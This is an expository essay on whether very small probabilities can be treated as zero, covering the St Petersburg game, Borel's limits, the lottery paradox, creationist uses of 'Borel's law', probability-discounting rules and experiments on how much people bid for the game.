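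A St Petersburg game limited to 20 tosses shows the connection. Its price under the ordinary rule is 10 écus. With 10 écus, Paul can reproduce the game's prizes by making fair bets on the coin. He first stakes 9 on heads. If tails comes up, he has 1 écu left, which is the prize for tails on the first toss. If heads comes up, he has 19 and stakes 17, so that tails leaves him with 2 écus and heads with 36. He can continue like this to the last toss. Each extra toss raises the capital he needs by half an écu, so no finite sum is enough for a game with no limit on the number of tosses.

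None of this requires a cutoff, and using one would lead to the wrong conclusion. A gambler who ignored the 1/1,024 chance of ten straight losses would think the doubling system guaranteed a profit.

Borel's limits can also be applied to the game. The probability that it ends on the nineteenth toss is 1/524,288, and on the twentieth 1/1,048,576, so under the human limit of 10⁻⁶ only the first 19 tosses count. By the formula *N*/2, the game is then worth 9½ écus, 3 more than under Buffon's limit. The terrestrial limit gives 24½ écus and the cosmic limit 83, both more than the 20 écus that Cramer thought no sensible person would pay. Nothing in the game itself justifies choosing the human limit over the other two.

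### Can an improbable event be impossible?

German writers mostly rejected the principle. In an 1886 book, the philosopher Johannes von Kries argued that it repeated d'Alembert's mistake. He accepted Bernoulli's theorem, but thought it proved only that a large gap between frequency and probability is as unlikely as some other unlikely event, such as a long run of successes. He did not think it established what will actually happen. In his 1903 textbook, Emanuel Czuber named Bernoulli, d'Alembert and Buffon among the advocates of moral certainty and declared them all wrong, because an event can still happen however small its probability.

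Taken literally, Czuber's objection is correct. Someone who makes a million independent predictions, each with a one in a million chance of failing, has a 63 per cent chance of being wrong at least once. So "never" is an exaggeration on the human scale, though it is harmless on the cosmic scale, where nobody will have enough occasions to see an exception. Shafer and Vovk regard the dispute with von Kries as partly a quibble about words, since both sides would act as if the event will not happen. But Cournot needed a definite prediction to connect the theory with experience. Von Kries proposed to make the connection through equally likely cases, identified by strict conditions on how they arise, but his proposal died out because no one knew how to apply it.

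The lottery paradox, which the American philosopher Henry Kyburg published in 1961, is harder to answer. France's old state lottery drew five numbers from 1 to 90, which allows 43,949,268 results, ignoring order. Each has a probability of about 2 in 100 million, well below Borel's human limit. The single law of chance therefore implies that none of them will occur, yet one must, as with d'Alembert's sequences of 100 tosses. Shafer reports that many mathematicians and philosophers today consider this objection decisive. He quotes the statistician Persi Diaconis and the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who call Cournot's principle "a remarkably persistent fallacy" and wonder whether great mathematicians used it to dismiss philosophical questions they did not want to face.

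The usual reply is that the event must be named in advance. A person who picks five numbers before the draw can safely predict that they will not all come up. After the draw, the winning set's low probability does not refute Borel's law, because nobody had singled out that set beforehand. The lottery's organisers reasoned in much the same way when, as Shafer notes, they ignored the possibility that anyone would guess all five numbers.

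Naming the result in advance does not fully resolve the paradox, though. Someone could list all 43,949,268 possible results before the draw and predict, for each one, that it will not occur. Every prediction would satisfy the rule, and one would be false.

Shafer's 2024 proposal addresses this. He replaces practical certainty with predictions, which a forecaster chooses to make and can make only in limited numbers. He also allows only *simple* high probabilities to serve as predictions, and he defines these in terms of betting. The probability of an event is the smallest starting capital from which a bettor, who may never go into debt, can be sure of reaching at least 1 if the event happens. A bettor can therefore multiply his money by 20 if an event of probability 1/20 happens. A probability is simple if a simple betting strategy is enough to prove it.

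A bettor who starts with 1 écu and always stakes everything on heads will have 1,048,576 écus after 20 heads in a row, and this strategy can be stated in one sentence. A particular jumble of 20 heads and tails is just as improbable, but the strategy that wins as much from it has to specify each bet separately. This difference gives a reason to predict that the uniform run won't occur without predicting the same of every jumble. D'Alembert had wanted such a reason, and this one doesn't require his claim that the uniform run is less probable.

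Simplicity helps less with the lottery, where a bet on one set of numbers is about as simple as a bet on any other. Shafer's further advice, to count the total capital that a group of predictions uses, helps more. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets, predicting that one particular ticket will lose uses 1/1000. Predicting this of every ticket uses 1, so at least one of the predictions is certain to fail. The drawback is that a forecaster can no longer judge each small probability separately against a fixed limit, as Borel's scales suggest. How simple a strategy must be also remains a matter of judgment.

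The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti would have rejected even this. He considered prediction a kind of guessing and wanted probabilities to serve only as forecasts, which leave the outcome uncertain. Shafer disagrees with him only about the few cases in which the probability is both high and simple.

### "Borel's law" and the origin of life

Opponents of evolution have also used the cosmic limit. Ankerberg and Weldon (2002), in *The Evolution of Life, Probability Considerations and Common Sense*, write that Borel devised his law to show that some things will never happen beyond a certain point, and compare evolution to televisions turning into elephants. A typical argument starts with a protein of 150 amino acids. Each can be any of 20 kinds, so about 10¹⁹⁵ sequences are possible. The chance of assembling a given one at random is far below 10⁻⁵⁰, and opponents conclude that life cannot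 have arisen naturally.

Thomas Robson answers the mathematical part in the National Center for Science Education's *Creationism and Pseudomathematics* (2000). Some result has to occur, as in the lottery. A computer that generates 100 random digits always produces a sequence whose probability was 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Robson takes Borel to mean that nobody can rationally predict such an event, so the law again applies only to an event that someone names beforehand. Nobody named the particular proteins found in living things beforehand, and other sequences might have served the same function.

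William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design, later proposed a more cautious limit of 10⁻¹⁵⁰. He multiplied 10⁸⁰ particles in the observable universe by 10⁴⁵ possible changes of state per second and by 10²⁵ seconds. This allows for more occasions than Borel did, and Dembski applies the limit only to events that fit a specified pattern. But using the limit still requires a probability to compare with it. The figure for the protein assumes that all the amino acids come together at once and at random. According to the Talk.Origins Archive's *Probability of Abiogenesis FAQs*, modern theories of the origin of life do not require this.

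Borel himself declined to apply his law to the origin of life. He wrote that the probability of life appearing by chance is too complex to calculate, even to its order of magnitude. He compared the problem to the growth of a crystal in a solution, where assuming that the molecules fall into place at random would ignore the properties of matter that make crystals form.

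## Whether a cutoff can guide decisions

Borel advised people to act as if sufficiently improbable events were impossible. As a rule for decisions, this advice has an exact form. Choose a cutoff, ε. For each option, list the possible outcomes with their probabilities and utilities, and replace every probability below ε with zero. Then choose the option with the highest expected utility over the outcomes that remain:

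value of an option = Σ *pᵢ* *u*(*xᵢ*), counting only outcomes with *pᵢ* ≥ ε.

Some versions also scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add to 1. This hardly affects Buffon's price for the St Petersburg game, since the 13 tosses he should have kept have a total probability of 8,191/8,192. Scaling matters more when the rule removes many outcomes.

### The case for a cutoff

The best argument for a cutoff is that utility alone does not resolve the St Petersburg paradox. Karl Menger showed in 1934 that every unbounded utility function, like Daniel Bernoulli's logarithm, gives the game infinite expected utility if the prizes grow fast enough, as Neugebauer (2010) recounts in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*. If utility has no upper limit, Peter can always find a prize for toss *n* whose utility is at least 2ⁿ. The probability of winning it is 1/2ⁿ, so each toss adds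 at least 1 to the expected utility. If utility is the square root of the prize, as Cramer proposed, prizes of 4, 16, 64 and 256 écus, and so on, are enough. With a cutoff of 1/10,000, only the first 13 tosses of that game count, so its expected utility is 13, the same as that of a sure 169 écus.

Menger concluded that utility must have an upper bound, though he also suggested giving small probabilities less weight and ignoring the smallest. A bound keeps expected utility finite, but it can distort choices in which no probability is small. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that ten billion years of happy life come very close to the bound. They compare two gambles on a fair coin. The first gives those years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on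 tails. Near the bound, the extra years add almost nothing, so the extra second of misery can make the second gamble worse. A cutoff avoids this result because it leaves probabilities of 1/2 unchanged.

The philosopher Bradley Monton named the rule "Nicolausian discounting", after Nicolas Bernoulli's proposal of 1714. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), he defends it using the St Petersburg game and Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. If you think there is one chance in 10²⁰ that he will keep his word, a promise of 10³⁰ écus has an expectation of 10¹⁰ écus, far more than the wallet contains. Monton objects that people who follow such calculations will very probably end up poor and close to death for no good reason. He would treat very small probabilities as zero whatever the utilities.

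Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, half of Borel's terrestrial limit. It rules out the mugger's offer, but it still allows about 50 tosses of the St Petersburg game to count, and these are worth about 25 écus at face value. Someone who uses this threshold therefore needs another reason to refuse to pay Cramer's price of 20 écus.

Insurance offers a more practical use for negligible probabilities. In the 1780s, according to Pradier's *L'actuariat au siècle des Lumières* (2003), Condorcet and Laplace in France and Tetens in Denmark calculated the probability that an insurance company would go bankrupt. A company can make that probability as small as it likes by holding enough money. Suppose it insures 10,000 people, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of making a claim that year. It expects 100 claims. It needs enough money for about 132 claims to keep the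 risk of ruin below 1/1,000, and for about 139 to keep it below 1/10,000. The company treats it as impossible that total claims will exceed its funds, but it doesn't treat any one person's claim as impossible.

### Risks that add up

Suppose a man faces a 1/20,000 risk of death each day, half of Buffon's limit, and could remove it with a precaution that takes one minute. Under the rule the risk counts for nothing, so every morning he saves the minute. Over 40 years, or 14,610 days, his chance of dying from it is

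1 − (19,999/20,000)¹⁴'⁶¹⁰ ≈ 52 per cent.

The same thing can happen in one afternoon. Suppose one ball will be drawn from an urn of 20,000 numbered balls, and someone is offered one cent for each number he picks, on the condition that he dies if one of his numbers is drawn. Each pick adds a 1/20,000 risk of death. If he considers the picks one at a time, he can accept 19,999 of them and face almost certain death for less than 200 dollars.

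Nicholas Smith's *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014) defends ignoring sufficiently small probabilities. Yoaav Isaacs replied in *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016) that anyone who ignores them and never chooses an option that is worse in every case must be willing to take arbitrarily high risks for arbitrarily small rewards.

A defender of cutoffs can answer that people should judge whole policies instead of single acts. Taking the precaution every day for 40 years removes a 52 per cent chance of death, which is far above any proposed cutoff. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues similarly that wearing a seatbelt reduces an overall risk, and so does not commit anyone to arbitrary sacrifices for a one in a million chance of a huge payoff.

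This answer saves the man's life but leaves the cutoff with little use. Under Buffon's limit, he may ignore a daily risk over 40 years only if it is below about 1 in 146 million. Whether he may ignore a risk also depends on how long he will be exposed to it, so a one-day visitor may ignore a risk that a resident facing it the same day may not.

Zhao draws a stronger conclusion about moral decisions in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*. He argues that when people consider the larger series each decision belongs to, all but the most risk-averse would prefer to maximise expected value every time. If he is right, judging whole policies is a reason to give up the cutoff.

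### How to count outcomes

Suppose an operation carries a 1/1,000 risk of death, well above Buffon's limit, and the surgeon lists twenty possible causes of death, each with a probability of 1/20,000. If each cause counts as a separate outcome, the rule ignores all of them and the operation appears perfectly safe. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues more generally that the results of a rule for ignoring unlikely states depend on how one describes the world.

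Grouping equally bad outcomes solves the problem with the surgeon's list, but it does not help when every outcome has a slightly different value. Suppose a lottery has 20,000 tickets, each with a different prize, from 1,001 to 21,000 écus in steps of one. Each prize has a probability of 1/20,000, so under the rule a ticket is worth nothing, although it is certain to pay more than 1,000 écus.

Beckstead and Thomas therefore propose ignoring the extreme tails of the distribution, which they call tail discounting. Their rule sets aside the worst outcomes, up to a total probability of ε, and the best outcomes, up to the same total. It then takes the expectation of the rest and uses the tails only to break ties. With ε at 1/10,000, the lottery loses two tickets at each end and is worth 11,000½ écus. The operation keeps about nine tenths of its risk of death, however finely the surgeon divides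 that risk. The St Petersburg game is worth about 6.7 écus, close to the 6½ that the ordinary cutoff gives.

A cutoff has a drawback near the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas compare two chances of creating good lives, one just below the threshold and the other just above it. Under tail discounting, the first is no better than the second, even if the first would create 10⁸⁰ lives and the second only one.

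Tail discounting also permits some gambles with very little chance of success. In another of their examples, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the chance of any extra life is below 1 in 10²¹. Someone who uses Buffon's limit, in either form, stops after 9,205 exchanges, when that chance has already fallen to about 1 in 10,000.

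### A free chance of a prize

Two envelopes each contain 10 écus. The second also contains a ticket with a 1/20,000 chance of a million écus. A person who takes the second envelope can't do worse and might do much better. But if we ignore probabilities below 1/10,000, the ticket has no value and the envelopes are equally good. This violates dominance, the principle that an option is better if it is never worse and sometimes better.

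Monton can break the tie in favour of the second envelope, and tail discounting does the same. But a tie-breaker has no effect if the prices differ at all. If the second envelope costs one cent more, the person chooses the first and gives up an expectation of 50 écus to save a cent. Barrington describes a related problem, in which a person who assigns an event zero probability will not bet on it at any odds and is indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one.

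A cutoff can also lead someone to sell a chance and then buy it back for more. Suppose someone will receive a ticket if a coin lands heads, and the ticket has a 1/8,000 chance of winning a million écus. Before the toss, her chance of the million is 1/16,000, which is below her cutoff, so she ignores it and sells her claim for 1 écu. If the coin lands heads, the chance rises to 1/8,000 and the ticket is worth 125 écus to her, so she buys it back for 100. Compared with keeping her claim, she gains 1 écu on tails and loses 99 on heads. She could foresee this and refuse to sell, but then she would be acting on a chance below her cutoff. Petra Kosonen discusses this kind of exploitation in *Probability Discounting and Money Pumps* and thinks it undermines the case for ignoring small probabilities.

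Unbounded utility without a cutoff also causes a problem with dominance. An example is a pair of independent St Petersburg games, *A* and *B*, with prizes in units of utility. Whatever prize *B* yields will be finite, so its owner would then rather have *A*, whose expected utility is infinite. Yet *A* and *B* have the same odds and prizes, so *A* cannot be better than *B*. Tail discounting avoids this because it gives both games a finite value.

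### Two sides of the line

Nicolas Bernoulli and d'Alembert both worried about treating two almost equal chances differently. Suppose a person values death as a loss of 1,000,000 écus and ignores risks below Buffon's limit. A 1/9,999 risk of death then counts as a loss of about 100 écus, and a 1/10,001 risk counts as nothing. The person would pay about 100 écus to exchange the larger risk for the smaller, but nothing to remove the smaller risk entirely. At the same valuation of death, the difference between the two risks is worth only about 0.02 écus.

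The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Hey and colleagues quote, saw no good theoretical reason to choose 10⁻⁵ over 10⁻¹⁰ as a cutoff. But he also rejected the view that it is an unforgivable sin to describe something extremely improbable as impossible. This is a fair defence of rounding small probabilities to zero, but such rounding is harmless only if it barely changes the result.

Smith takes a more flexible approach and lets the cutoff vary with context. It could be lower for larger stakes, as with Buffon's two limits. But a cutoff inversely proportional to the prize cannot cut off the St Petersburg game partway. Every toss adds half an écu to the expected value, so such a rule either keeps all the tosses or drops them all.

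Cibinel (2023) argues that a varying cutoff leads either to accepting extreme long shots again or to cyclic preferences. The devil's tickets show how a cycle can arise. Suppose a person comparing two neighbouring tickets sets the cutoff below both probabilities, and so prefers each new ticket to the last. When comparing the first ticket with the 50,000th, the person sets the cutoff above 1 in 10²¹ and prefers the first. For every ticket, there is then another that the person prefers, so they could keep paying to swap tickets for ever.

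Kosonen's essay *Expected Value Fanaticism* lists another option, knowledge-based discounting, in which a person ignores outcomes she knows will not happen, whatever their exact probability. This removes the numerical cutoff, but it requires deciding whether anyone can know that a particular lottery ticket will lose.

Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory faces some difficulty of this kind. Suppose a large enough increase in a prize can always offset a slight fall in its probability. A chain of such exchanges then leads from a sure gain to a tiny chance of a vast one. If each exchange is an improvement, and improvements carry over from step to step, the tiny chance is better than the sure gain. Anyone who rejects that conclusion must refuse some exchange or deny that improvements carry over. A bound on utility and a cutoff both lead to refusing an exchange. So the awkward treatment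 of nearly equal chances is not enough by itself to rule out a cutoff, though this argument doesn't support any particular number.

### What people pay

Nicolas Bernoulli inferred his cutoff of 1/32 from what he thought people would pay for the St Petersburg game. Neugebauer varied the largest prize to test whether people ignore small probabilities. If they do, raising a very unlikely prize should not change their bids.

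In 2007, 137 economics students in Hanover bid their own money in auctions to play the game. Depending on the group, the prize was capped at 250, 1,000 or 10,000 euros, or had no stated limit. The highest bidder paid the second-highest bid, which gives people a reason to bid what the game is worth to them. The median bids were between 1.50 and 2.01 euros, with no significant difference between the groups.

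Neugebauer and two student researchers then questioned 361 people in a Hanover student restaurant. The median offer was 1 euro when the largest prize was 10 euros, 2 when it was 16, and 3 when it was 32, 50, 100 or 1,000. These offers were hypothetical, and of the 99 people who offered 5 euros or more, only 19 bought the game when they could have it for 5.

A further set of auctions in Granada, again with the students' own money, gave these results:

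| Largest prize in euros | Bidders | Expectation | Median bid | Mean bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 40 | 3.00 | 1.10 | 1.44 |
| 32 | 44 | 3.50 | 1.58 | 2.06 |
| 64 | 59 | 4.00 | 1.50 | 2.09 |
| 128 | 28 | 4.50 | 1.94 | 2.16 |
| 1,024 | 62 | 6.00 | 2.00 | 2.12 |

Bids rose significantly when the largest prize went from 16 to 32 euros, and then levelled off. Neugebauer concludes that people behave as if they ignored probabilities below 1/32, as Nicolas had supposed.

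The evidence that bids stay level is weaker than it looks. Each comparison among the four longer Granada games had at most a 42 per cent chance of detecting a small difference. Neugebauer multiplies the chances of a miss to get a combined figure of 98.6 per cent for all three studies, but this is valid only if the tests are independent, and several use the same group of bidders.

Diminishing marginal utility could also produce the levelling off. If a player values money by Daniel Bernoulli's logarithm and ignores other wealth, the game is worth 1.96 euros when the largest prize is 32 euros and 2.00 euros when it is 1,024 euros. No auction of this size could detect a difference of 4 cents.

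Some people may bid according to a typical result. Hayden and Platt (2009), in *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, found that bids for a game with real money were usually less than twice the smallest payoff. Half of all games pay only the smallest prize, however large the biggest one is. A rule based only on the typical result could partly explain why bids were low, but not why they rose between 16 and 32 euros.

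Even clear evidence that people neglect small probabilities would not make neglecting them rational, just as giving them too much weight is not rational merely because people who buy lottery tickets often do it. Neugebauer himself thinks it prudent to insure against rare disasters and sensible not to stake much on rare prizes. The bids involve a few euros, and a cutoff of 1/32 would be absurd for larger stakes, since someone who applied it everywhere would accept a 1 in 40 chance of death for one euro.
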